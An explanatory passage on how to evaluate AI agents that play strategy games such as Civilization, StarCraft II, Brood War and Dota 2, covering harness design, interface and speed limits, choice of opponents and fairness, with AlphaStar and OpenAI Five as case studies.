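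Part of the Vox Deorum team later built a Civilization V benchmark, also called *CivBench* but unrelated to the Civilization VI benchmark. Its cost figures work out at about $0.65 a game for GPT-OSS-120B and $52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any discounts, even though both models set only the strategy and Sonnet read slightly less text. Using an expensive model for strategy alone can therefore cost as much as the cheaper games of direct play.

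Besides model fees, the budget has to cover machine time. The team estimates that each of the benchmark's eight-player games occupied a four-core machine for 24 hours, so anyone planning hundreds of games needs many machines running at once, even with a cheap model.

### The same division in StarCraft II

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) describes TextStarCraft II, an environment in which a language model can order buildings, units and research, send a scout, or launch an attack on the enemy base. Python scripts written for the environment then choose where each building goes and what each unit shoots at. Orders such as "train five workers" are more specific than Vox Deorum's weights and leave little to interpret.

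The opponent was StarCraft II's built-in AI, mostly at level 5 of 10. GPT-4 won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, and Claude 2.1 won 3. Twenty games per model are too few to tell whether GPT-4 played better than GPT-3.5, but Claude 2.1's much lower total suggests that the choice of model mattered even though the scripts stayed the same.

The prompt also affected the results. With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 won none of its games at level 5. With a prompt that asked for an overview of the situation, an analysis, a plan and a decision, it won half. At level 6 it won only about 8%, even with the better prompt. The scripts were identical in both conditions, so the improvement at level 5 must come from the orders. This makes shared tactics useful for comparing prompts. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method on an agent called EpicStar,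 removing parts of its memory and reasoning while keeping the model and other conditions constant.

The results are harder to interpret as a measure of strategic skill. Ma and colleagues also trained small models on records of GPT-3.5's games. One with 1.8 billion parameters won 8 of 20 games at level 5 and 5 of 10 against a human player of middling (Gold) rank. The small models had lost much of their variety and mainly mass-produced one unit, the stalker. Evidently, a narrow routine can win often if competent scripts carry it out. Running a fixed list of build orders through the same scripts would show how many of these wins require a language model.

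Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts may restrict the range of strategies. For instance, a plan that depends on luring an army out of position is useless if no script can perform the retreat.

### Replacing only diplomacy

*Digital Player* replaces less of the built-in opponent. Its software for Unciv has a switch for each kind of action, so a researcher can give diplomacy to the model and leave the rest to the game's own rules. The agent, CivAgent, considers its position every five turns and can take up to three actions, such as declaring war, seeking peace, proposing an alliance or asking another civilization to join an attack. The other side then negotiates before agreeing or refusing. This adds about five seconds per turn. The separation isn't perfect, because the agent can also choose a technology and a general priority for production.

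The main experiment put four versions of CivAgent, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, into 50 matches of up to 250 turns. The version with a single basic prompt averaged 17.6 points for civilization strength, and one that split the decision into several steps averaged 18.2. Adding the simulator raised the average to 24.9, and adding reflection on past matches raised it to 39.2. The best version also had more of its proposals accepted. The game's rules controlled unit movement in every version, so the gap probably comes from diplomacy and the few other choices the agent controlled.

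This experiment doesn't show whether any version is better than Unciv's own diplomacy, because the built-in AI did not play in any of the four seats. The four averages also add up to about 100, as shares of a total would, so a gain for one version appears as a loss for the others. Replacing one CivAgent with an unmodified built-in player would have allowed a comparison with Unciv's diplomacy without extra model calls.

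Isolating diplomacy makes it easier to compare models with people, because the people don't have to play an entire game. In a separate bargaining exercise, a buyer and a seller had up to four rounds to agree on a price, and were scored on where it fell between their two limits. Human experts did better on average than all five language models in both roles. The exercise only tests haggling over one deal, whereas diplomacy in a full game is hard because a player may need the other side's help fifty turns later.

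### Letting the model write the player

A model can also write a program before the game starts that then plays on its own. It runs as fast as a built-in AI, so a researcher can play thousands of games without using the model again. The program also behaves consistently, and anyone can inspect its code.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) tested how readable such programs are in games played for chips. Researchers wrote ordinary-language descriptions of 100 programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked independent readers to predict the programs' moves. The readers were right in all 755 sampled situations. Few records of a language model's reasoning would let readers predict its moves that well. But readable programs are also easier to exploit. Language models that saw an opponent's program before playing it gained about 0.7 chips a game, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.3.

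Models can produce new tactical ideas in this way. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a language model repeatedly modified programs for a team game in which players defend territory and chase opponents. Its additions included two tactics that were not in the programs it started from. One tries 23 possible directions of movement and simulates the next 1.5 seconds of each, and the other pulls the defensive line back as teammates die.

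This arrangement partly measures programming skill. In *GENSTRAT*, four of the 40 programs attributed to a smaller model were a default that always takes the first available option, used because the software had twice failed to parse what the model wrote, so their results reflect a formatting failure rather than poor strategy. A finished program also can't hold a conversation, or change its plan when a rival does something new unless its code already provides for that. The arrangement would therefore be a poor way to study how a model treats an ally, though it would work well for testing whether the model understands the rules well enough to exploit them.

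### Crediting the model or the built-in code

Whenever code and model share the work, the code may hide the model's weaknesses or limit its strengths. In *Vox Deorum*, the same tactical code defended the cities in all three conditions, so the near-identical survival rates, around 97.5%, may owe more to that code than to any strategist. *CivRealm*'s agents had no such protection when the pirates attacked. Conversely, a model that plans an excellent invasion gets no benefit if the tactical code lands the troops badly.

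Chen and colleagues reply that their models pursued different victories, adopted different policies and changed course at different rates while using the same tactics. These differences are good evidence that the model's choices affect the game, but weaker evidence of skill, since a strategist that chose its aims at random would also play differently from the built-in AI.

The Civilization V *CivBench* provides some evidence that better strategy can win considerably more games with the tactics held fixed. An agent with neutral weights and random technologies and policies rated 161 Elo points below the built-in strategy.

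It is less clear whether the tactics also impose a ceiling on performance. None of the seven language models in that benchmark consistently beat the built-in strategy overall, and the best were level with it. A ceiling could explain this result, but the models may also be no better at strategy than a set of rules that volunteers have refined for over a decade.

Some failures arise from splitting control between the model and the built-in code. In Vox Deorum, the model can't declare war or propose a treaty. It can only adjust the persona, and the built-in code determines when to act on it. The code may therefore start a war that the model hasn't prepared for. Chen and colleagues point out that this could make the models look worse than they are.

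The weights cause a similar problem. The later benchmark lets models set 34 of them directly, and its designers concede that it is unclear what a setting such as "offense = 75" means. The models often made small changes and watched what happened, so their results partly measure how well they learned the controls.

Other errors seem to come more from the model itself. Chen and colleagues saw models choose WinningWars while they were losing, which hastened their defeat. The menu describes the option as suitable for a player who is already winning, so the models had the information they needed. But the name could also be read as a goal. Renaming the option and replaying the same saved positions would show how much the name contributed to the mistake.

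Testing each part without the other shows more clearly what each contributes. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) did this in a combat simulation, where a learned component set objectives and scripts handled some of the tactics. Over five random seeds, the combined agent averaged about 490 points against a scripted opponent. Against the same opponent, the scripted agent averaged −1 and a purely learned agent averaged −603, so neither part alone explains the combined agent's score. Vox Deorum's baseline corresponds to the scripted agent, but the study did not test a language model that also moves the units.

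Changing the quality of the tactics would test for hidden weaknesses more directly. Suppose the built-in strategy wins 25% of its games and the model wins 24%. The researcher then makes the tactical code worse for the tested seat only. If the built-in strategy drops to 20% and the model to 10%, the original tactics were compensating for the model's poor decisions. If both drop to 20%, they were not. Improving the tactics tests for a ceiling in the same way, because a model held back by the original tactics should gain more than the built-in strategy.

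How decisions are split between the model and the built-in code matters even more when a study is about the model's conduct. In Vox Deorum, the built-in code decides when to declare war, so a researcher who counted declarations could wrongly attribute them to a model that had only asked for a bolder persona. The log should record who made each decision and what the model had requested at the time. *Digital Player*'s arrangement suits such studies better because CivAgent declares war itself, which it did between about 10 and 19 times a game, depending on the version.

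## What the agent sees and how fast it may act

The harness has to send the agent the state of the game and pass the agent's orders back. People see the game on a screen and give orders with a mouse and keyboard. Most agents use none of these, so the game can be easier or harder for them than for a person, even under the same rules.

### Views and controls

| Interface | What is easier than for a person | What is harder |
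|---|---|---|
| Engine data: a list of units with exact positions and health | Nothing on the screen to overlook or misread | Seeing the shape of a battle in hundreds of coordinates |
| Text summary of the game | Someone has already picked out what matters | Planning around anything the summary omits |
| Screen image | Little, since people see the same picture | Reading small numbers and telling crowded units apart |
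| Commands sent to the engine | No slips of the mouse, and any unit is in reach | Naming the exact unit and place every time |
| High-level orders, such as "attack the enemy base" | Ordinary code does the moving and aiming | Any manoeuvre that no order covers |
| Keyboard and mouse | Little, apart from steadier clicking | Turning one decision into several exact steps |

A harness can pair any of these views with any of the controls. Even when engine data leaves out units that the rules hide, it can give an agent more information than a person gets from the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-documented example. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, 2019) notes that AlphaStar's data included the armour upgrades of visible enemies, the time until each could attack again, and units standing behind other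 units. People have to remember or infer these things.

A text summary may include conclusions the agent would otherwise have to reach itself, as Vox Deorum's does when it names the main competitor. The agent may get other facts only if it requests them, and it can lose because it never does.

SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games that Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, sees and acts much as a human player does. Built on the company's Gemini model, it watches the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. Such an agent can play a game whose maker offers no programming interface. In a game like Civilization, though, it could lose because it misread a treasury of 180 gold as 780 or clicked the wrong city, and the final score would look like the result of bad planning. Even with an ordinary screen and controls, a program can also click faster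 and more accurately than a person unless the harness prevents it.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, while TLO normally played a different race.

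DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, explains that the agent read data for every visible unit on the map at once, as if it were playing fully zoomed out. A human player sees about one screen at a time and has to keep moving the camera. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and it rated almost as high on an internal leaderboard as one with the full view. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

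New evidence soon weakened both parts of this argument. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hot-keys had raised TLO's action count and that AlphaStar's bursts of actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The camera version also lost its only game against MaNa. Under the news item *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one reader proposed replacing the headline with two scores, 10–0 for the full view and 0–1 for the camera. DeepMind could not use its leaderboard to answer that objection, because it ranked agents by their games against other agents.

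Rick Korzekwa, of the research group AI Impacts, studied the replays and shows in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) that averages were the wrong thing to compare. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270. In their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached a rate of 615 and AlphaStar 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when nearly every action moved, aimed or protected a unit.

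Korzekwa then measured five-second peaks in 15 games between professionals. In combat they mostly fell between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding wasted clicks and orders to factories. In its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's peak was never much below 500. He concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors of that size would not close the gap.

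The camera version's loss is harder to explain. Korzekwa suggests that the camera overloaded the agent, that the agent had trained too little, or that AlphaStar had always had weaknesses that MaNa needed several games to find. He favours the first two explanations. The agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and it had trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But the view, the training time and MaNa's experience had all changed, and a single game cannot show how much each contributed to the loss.

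### The revised limits

DeepMind presented a more restricted agent in October 2019, in the Nature paper and in a second post, also called DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It had worked out the limits with professional players and Blizzard employees.

The new agent had to choose where to point a camera. It could not place buildings outside the camera's view, and it learned little about enemy units there beyond their owner and location. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and each camera move counted as one.

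The cap of 22 actions in five seconds works out to 264 a minute. However, one agent action can select units, tell them which ability to use and pick a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions. By that counter, the cap could allow up to 792 actions a minute. An agent could also use all 22 actions in one second without breaking the cap. In practice, AlphaStar's peaks stayed well below those of its human opponents, although Korzekwa points out that human peaks include people holding down a key to repeat an order.

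Two delays slowed the agent further. It took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. It also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected.

AlphaStar still had some advantages. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate inside the view. Vinyals and colleagues say it rarely seemed to use these abilities because it had first learned by imitating people. TLO found the new agent fair to play and noticed that it missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He is a good judge of the game, but he advised the team and is an author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent.

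### The league and the Grandmaster result

The new AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing against other agents. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones, so DeepMind built a league. Main agents tried to beat every other agent, while agents called exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days and kept almost 900 frozen versions of them as opponents.

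DeepMind tested the final agents on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, where they played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The agent for each race played 30 games. On Blizzard's Elo-like scale, the agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league, and higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players.

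Grandmaster level is still some way below the best players. TLO's rating at the time was about 6,336. Under the formula that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard, AlphaStar would beat an opponent with that rating in about 46% of games when it played Protoss, 31% when it played Terran and 19% when it played Zerg.

The result shows that an agent with a limited camera and a capped action rate can play at Grandmaster level without seeing the whole map at once. It doesn't show how much the wider view and faster bursts had contributed to the ten wins, because the October agent also had a new league, longer training, three races to play and different opponents. The paper also acknowledges that because the games were anonymous, people rarely knew what they were facing and had little chance to look for a weakness and use it again. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar games from that summer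 in which the agent walled itself into its own base or kept using a tactic that had already failed.

Smaller experiments in the paper, on one map and mostly with Protoss against Protoss, come closer to isolating the effect of the interface. Giving the agent a camera made it weaker. Training it with a much lower action cap also made it weaker, as one would expect, but so did training it with a higher one. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions concentrates on controlling units in battle and learns fewer strategies. Because this result is about how a cap affects learning, it doesn't show whether a trained agent would gain from extra speed, or whether the December agents did.

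### Thinking on the game's clock

Slow replies count against a language model in a real-time game. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow, September 2026) tested how models cope with this by having coding agents play StarCraft: Brood War live against one another. Each setting combines a model with an effort level, which is the amount of reasoning the model is told to do. The 171 matches are exactly enough for 19 settings to play each other once. The table shows two OpenAI models, Astra and 5.6 Sol, at three effort levels each.

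| Model and effort | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra, extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| 5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| 5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol, extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

Astra's best setting won all 18 of its games while giving an order about once every five seconds. Both Astra and Sol acted less often when they thought longer. Astra won more often as it thought longer, while Sol won most often at a middle setting, but 18 games per setting are too few to establish either pattern. Even the difference between 18 wins at one Astra setting and 14 at another could be luck. Speed alone didn't decide these games, since a smaller OpenAI model, 5.6 Luna at low effort, took almost twice as many actions as Astra's best setting and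 won half its matches.

Astra's unbeaten record measures its skill only relative to the other models, and Swerdlow judged every model a beginner. He thinks a human beginner would have won every game by building gun turrets beside the enemy base at the start, a well-known early attack.

Some tactics worked because the opponents were slow. OpenAI's agents often sent a single worker across the map to harass the other side's workers, and the opposing agent would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. The tactic would be much less effective against an opponent that responded immediately, or in a game that paused while the agents decided what to do.

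Agents can sit idle for reasons other than long thinking. In one match, xAI's Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort sent six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit, but the log records only 11,138 tokens of reasoning. Generating that many tokens would take less than two minutes at the speed Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-OSS-120B, and about 15 minutes at a tenth of that speed. Unless the log is incomplete, something else accounts for most of the 43 minutes. Swerdlow thinks Grok failed to keep observing and acting. A timestamp on each observation, reply and command would show whether the delays came from the model, the harness or neither.

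If a model writes a program beforehand to play for it, its thinking time no longer affects the match. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ program that plays Brood War as Protoss, with practice games along the way. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, still won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. Slow replies are therefore not the only reason these models fall short of strong play, although an hour of programming is also very little compared with the work that goes into a leading human-written program.

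### Stopping the clock

Another remedy is to pause the game while the model thinks. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does this to test models that can read images in Beyond All Reason, a game with very large armies. In a full game, the harness sends the model a small map of the whole battlefield, some close-up views and a text description once per minute of game time. The model then decides what to build and where to send its groups of units, while the game's own code finds the paths and picks the targets.

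Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of eight models, won all 30 duels against the easiest of three built-in opponents, 43% of those against the middle one and 30% of those against the hardest. It did far worse in larger games. With two allies against four opponents, it won 17% of games at the easiest level and none at the two harder levels. In four-way free-for-alls, it won 20% at the easiest level, 7% at the middle one and none at the hardest.

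Kim and colleagues also had people play through the same interface, a control that few other studies include. The people won every game at the two easier levels and at least 70% of games in each type of match at the hardest level, with ten games per setting. These results show that the view and the commands are sufficient to win, so the models' zeros can't be explained by an interface that made winning impossible.

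The models could still have won more or fewer games with a different harness, the software around the model. Against the easiest opponent in a duel, Gemini 3.7 Flash won 17% of its games in a harness adapted from Ma and colleagues' work on StarCraft II, 43% and 80% in two others, and 100% in the one Kim and colleagues designed. The eight models' win rates in that last harness ranged from 20% to 100%, so changing the harness affected the score about as much as changing the model. Kim and colleagues adapted the other three harnesses to the new game themselves, which may have put those harnesses at a disadvantage.

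They also removed parts of their own harness one at a time, in duels against the middle opponent:

| Version of the harness | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 43% |
| No new plan when something urgent happens | 33% |
| No images | 20% |
| No memory | 20% |
| No plans with follow-up orders | 13% |
| No control of units in groups | 7% |

With 30 games per version, the drop from 43% to 33% could easily be chance, and the drop to 20% is only suggestive. The drop to 7% is too large to dismiss. The model, the opponent and the rules were the same as in the 43% version, but the model had to command its army without groups, and without the follow-up plans and urgent changes that depend on them. Someone who saw only the 7% result would probably have concluded that the model was bad at strategy.

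Because the game pauses while a model decides, one that needs five seconds and one that needs ten minutes play under the same conditions, so the scores don't predict how either would do in live play. A minute of game time passes between regular decisions, so an attack can begin and end before the model's next turn. The follow-up plans are partly meant to cover that gap.

### Telling a bad interface from a bad strategy

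Before the first game, a researcher should fix the agent's view, action rate and thinking time, and then publish them with the results.

A description of the test should state what the agent receives without asking, what it can look up and what the rules hide from it. It should include one complete example of an observation, which is more useful than a paragraph about it. If the action rate is capped, the description should define an action and state the window of time the cap covers. A limit on the average per minute lets an agent save its actions for one decisive battle, as AlphaStar did against MaNa, so the description should also give the action rate in the agent's fastest few seconds and report combat separately. It should also state whether the clock stops while the agent thinks, how often the harness requests a decision and how long the replies took. Reply times depend on the provider's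 computers as well as the model, so they may differ when someone repeats the test a month later.

Then the researcher changes one of the three and leaves the others alone. This is easy to get wrong. In September's StarSkirmish results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were level at the top. In October's, Astra was clearly ahead, and Opus 5.5 was in a group behind the second-placed model. Between the two sets of results, McPheeters had moved the models from a shared harness to each company's own tool and raised most of them from high to maximum reasoning effort, and either change could have caused the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5.

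Limiting what an agent sees can also limit how much it can do. Camera movements counted towards AlphaStar's action cap, so a narrower view left it fewer actions for everything else. If a wider view helps an agent, the researcher should repeat the comparison without counting camera movements towards the cap, to learn whether the agent had lacked information or actions.

If an agent learns by playing, researchers can also choose to change the limit before training, to see what the agent can learn under the new limit, or afterwards, to see how much the trained agent depends on the old one. A general-purpose language model needs no retraining, but its instructions must describe the new interface correctly, or its score will reflect a misunderstanding of the interface.

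Suppose a language-model agent takes 40 seconds to reply in a live StarCraft match. At 6:00 the harness sends it the state of the game, with no enemy in sight. Enemy soldiers appear at 6:05. The agent's reply arrives at 6:40 and, based on the 6:00 state, orders two more workers. The harness then sends a new state, but the base falls at 7:00, and the agent's order to bring every soldier home arrives only at 7:20. The record shows the agent training workers while the enemy destroys its base, which a reader could reasonably attribute to greed or neglect of defence.

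To check, the researcher reruns the game several times from a save at 6:00, keeping the same view and action cap but stopping the clock during each reply and asking for a decision every ten seconds of game time. If the agent now calls its soldiers home at 6:10 and usually holds the base, it lost the original game because it replied too slowly. If it orders more workers at 6:10, the researcher checks what the harness sent. The soldiers may have been outside the camera or missing from the summary, in which case the researcher changes only the view for the next run. If the harness did show the soldiers and the order to defend was available, but the agent still chose workers, its strategy was at fault.

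## Choosing opponents and keeping the contest fair

An agent's result depends on its opponents as well as on what it sees and how fast it may act. The opponents can be built-in AIs, fixed sets of programs, other models, copies of the agent, or people, and a win over each kind supports a different claim.

### Programs and copies

A game's built-in AI is the usual first opponent because it is almost free and anyone can use it to repeat the test, but an agent can win by learning its habits. This is harder against a fixed set of different programs. The *MicroRTS LLM Competition*, a 2026 contest in a small real-time strategy game, scores language models against six reference programs on two sizes of map. Three of the six are named after rushes, or early attacks, so a model that can survive one may already be close to a good score.

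A fixed roster of opponents makes scores comparable from month to month, but it also lets entrants prepare for those opponents. In the StarSkirmish contest, where models write programs that play Brood War, McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how much it had practised against the seven strongest programs on the roster. The practice may have improved the models' programs generally or only against those seven, or better models may choose harder practice. Adding a few opponents that no entrant has seen would help to separate these explanations.

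Two identical copies of an agent will each win about half their games, however good or bad they are. Copies are more useful when the researcher changes one, for instance by removing its memory, because any difference in win rates must then come from the change or from chance. Games against an earlier version show progress, but only relative to that version. OpenAI (2019) reported that the final version of OpenAI Five, its team of Dota 2 agents, won 99.9% of games against the version from August 2018. The older version had lost to professionals, so this result did not establish that the new one could beat them. The new version had also trained on the current release of the game, which gave it an advantage.

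### Difficulty levels that only add resources

A win at the highest difficulty level may be less impressive than it sounds, because the level may change very little about how the built-in AI plays. A bonus like those at StarCraft II's top three levels gives the AI more soldiers or reveals where to send them, but its decisions may follow the same rules as at lower levels.

Suppose a built-in AI with 50% more income always attacks six minutes into the game by the same road. An agent that has played it a thousand times can build its defences beside that road, destroy the army and win. The researcher can check what the agent learned by keeping the income bonus and changing the time and route of the attack. If the agent's win rate falls from 90% to 40%, it had mostly memorised when and where the attack would come. If the rate stays near 90%, the agent probably scouts and responds to what it finds.

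A loss to such an opponent is also hard to interpret, because an agent can make better decisions all game and still lose to an army twice the size of its own. Evaluators can treat the bonus as a handicap and raise it in steps. If one agent wins as often as it loses against the built-in AI at a 20% bonus and another does so at 60%, the second has shown a larger advantage over that AI. Neither figure predicts how the agents would do against an opponent that plays differently.

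### An undefeated beginner

When models play only one another, their results show only which one is best in the group. For example, OpenAI's Astra went unbeaten in Brood War Bench but still played like a beginner.

In an example from Swerdlow, OpenAI's agents often created separate helpers to run the economy, produce units and command the army. The helpers hardly communicated, so the army helper sent each new unit straight into an attack while the others were planning a larger force. Sending soldiers in one at a time is a common mistake among human beginners, and it does little harm when the opponent makes it too.

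A win rate or an Elo rating within this group would not reveal the problem, because the ratings could stay the same even if every model became twice as good. To measure absolute skill, a researcher needs a fixed standard, such as a program that never changes, a group of people with known ranks, or a task with a clear pass mark. For example, Swerdlow predicts that building gun turrets beside the enemy base beats every model. A researcher could test this prediction on Astra by having it play 20 games against a short script that uses this attack.

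*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI rated new versions of OpenAI Five during training by playing them against a pool of older agents with fixed ratings. Zero on the scale meant random play, and a lead of about 8.3 points meant an 80% chance of winning. The system avoided opponents more than ten points away, because a game with a nearly certain result gives little information about either player's exact strength. McPheeters anchored StarSkirmish's first scale similarly, setting the strongest human-written program at 100 and the weakest demonstration program at 0.

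A fixed opponent can become easier to beat simply because the game is updated. OpenAI's older agents had trained on earlier versions of Dota 2, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that playing against them on the latest version inflated the ratings of newer agents.

### People as opponents

Readers can understand a result against human players if the report states who the players were. Novices can show whether a person can learn the game through the agent's interface in a reasonable time. Ranked amateurs are numerous enough to show where an agent would rank in a whole population of players. Professionals are the most demanding opponents, but they are expensive, and few will play enough games for a precise estimate of the agent's strength.

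Pay and practice time also affect how well people play. In the summer of 2026, the research group Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varied experience to play the card game Earthborne Rangers under conditions as close as possible to those of its AI agents. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. A score of 10 or more, which the researchers labelled "better than AI", raised their pay by 25%, and a score of 15 or more raised it by 50%. The bonuses gave them a reason to keep improving, which a volunteer who plays only one game may not have. But the participants came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, so they may not represent players in general.

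A single expert is a much weaker standard. In KradleBench, a benchmark from November 2026, one expert human ranked second overall but first in combat, so the overall ranking doesn't hold for every skill. One player's results also can't establish where human experts as a group would rank. Another expert might have come first in everything or fifth, and only testing more players would show how much experts vary.

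It also matters whether people know they are playing a program. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to look for its weaknesses, whereas players who know can experiment on the program, sometimes for days.

### Seats, factions, maps and seeds

Two players can follow the same rules and still have unequal chances. In Dota 2, one team, called Radiant, starts in the bottom-left corner and the other in the top-right. Before either team had chosen any characters, OpenAI Five estimated that Radiant would win 54% of games if it chose first and 53% if it chose second. Experienced players also think Radiant has the better side.

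If one of two equal agents always played Radiant and won 54% of its games, it would appear to lead by about 28 Elo points. A researcher would need around 600 games before 54% clearly differed from 50%, so a small study could neither detect the advantage nor rule it out. Removing the advantage by swapping sides on every map, as Lucca did, is much easier. With four players, the tested agent should play the same number of games in each seat.

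Researchers also need to account for factions, the races or civilizations that players control. Giving both sides the same faction removes differences in faction strength, but the result then applies only to that pairing. Assigning factions at random tests a wider range of play but requires more games, and some agents will draw stronger factions than others unless the researcher balances the draws or adjusts for them, as the Vox Deorum team did.

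A mirrored map gives both players the same distances and resources. Many empire-building games generate uneven maps, and making them symmetrical would remove part of what the game tests, such as adapting to a poor start. Researchers can instead keep the uneven maps and fix the random seeds that generate them, so that every agent faces the same good and bad starts. They should keep the test seeds secret until the agents are final, or a developer could tune an agent to those maps.

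Finally, a baseline player should take the agent's seat under the same rules. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its four-player games, when a player equal to its opponents would be expected to win 25%. If the built-in AI wins 38% from the same seats, on the same maps and against the same opponents, most of the agent's 15-point advantage comes from the set-up.

### OpenAI Five and the world champions

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy base, usually after about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five used copies of the same network to play all five heroes on a team. It read game data directly and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in simple visual tests.

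The network learned from self-play. According to OpenAI, it began with random parameters and used no recordings of human games. It played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%, to guard against the forgetting that also led DeepMind to build AlphaStar's league. Berner and colleagues also varied the heroes and items between games to prepare the network for the variety of human play. Training ran for ten months and covered about 45,000 years of Dota.

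Dota 2 players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play only 17, so both sides were limited to those. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit, and ordinary scripts chose which items the program bought. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, but it was not improving fast enough to be ready for professionals.

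The smaller pool also affected how teams chose their heroes before the game. Teams take turns choosing, and some heroes are strong against others. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams, so OpenAI could calculate the program's estimated chance of winning for each and choose heroes accordingly. A pool of 117 would allow about 2 × 10^16, too many for that method, and the AI researcher Irpan (2019) points out that OpenAI would have needed a program that had learned to choose. Human teams also couldn't choose the other 100 heroes, which they might have used to counter the program's picks.

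OpenAI Five's early results against strong players were mixed. At a public event in August 2018, it beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes, according to OpenAI. It then won two games against a team of commentators and former professionals but lost the last, for which the audience had picked the heroes. Later that month it lost two of three private games against Team Secret, a professional team, and both its games at The International, the world championship.

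OpenAI kept training the program, and from October 2018 it won all 12 recorded games against professional teams. Two were mirror matches, in which both sides used the same heroes, so a better choice of heroes can't explain those wins. The program played the last two of the 12 games on 13 April 2019 against OG, the reigning world champions, and won in 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over the champions, OG, is strong evidence that it could play at the top level of this restricted game, especially after ten wins over other professionals. The result alone would be less convincing, because a team has a one-in-four chance of beating an equal opponent 2–0. Part of OpenAI Five's advantage in the first game may also have come from choosing heroes. Its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice.

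### Four days against the public

Two games were too few to show whether someone could find a reliable way to beat the program, so OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an experiment called Arena. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, some as soon as the heroes were chosen, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, about 99.0%, so the abandoned games raised the win rate only slightly.

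Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins unevenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. These numbers don't quite fit OpenAI's, because they would leave 23 wins for the other 25 teams, each of which won at least once. The totals would match if only two other teams had won three in a row.

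Luck is a poor explanation for the best team's record. ONE Esports says the team's ten wins were consecutive and credits a consistent strategy of split-pushing, in which players attack in separate places and avoid fighting the whole enemy team at once. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

Split-pushing may have worked because OpenAI Five had little practice against teams that kept refusing to fight. Berner and colleagues report that it relied heavily on large group battles, and that early versions fell far behind when the enemy avoided them. It trained against copies of itself, which also favored group battles. Confirming this explanation would require game records that show where its heroes went in the ten losses.

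OpenAI later trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the training system. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, but OpenAI Five did not split-push, so those games do not show how Rerun would have handled that strategy.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

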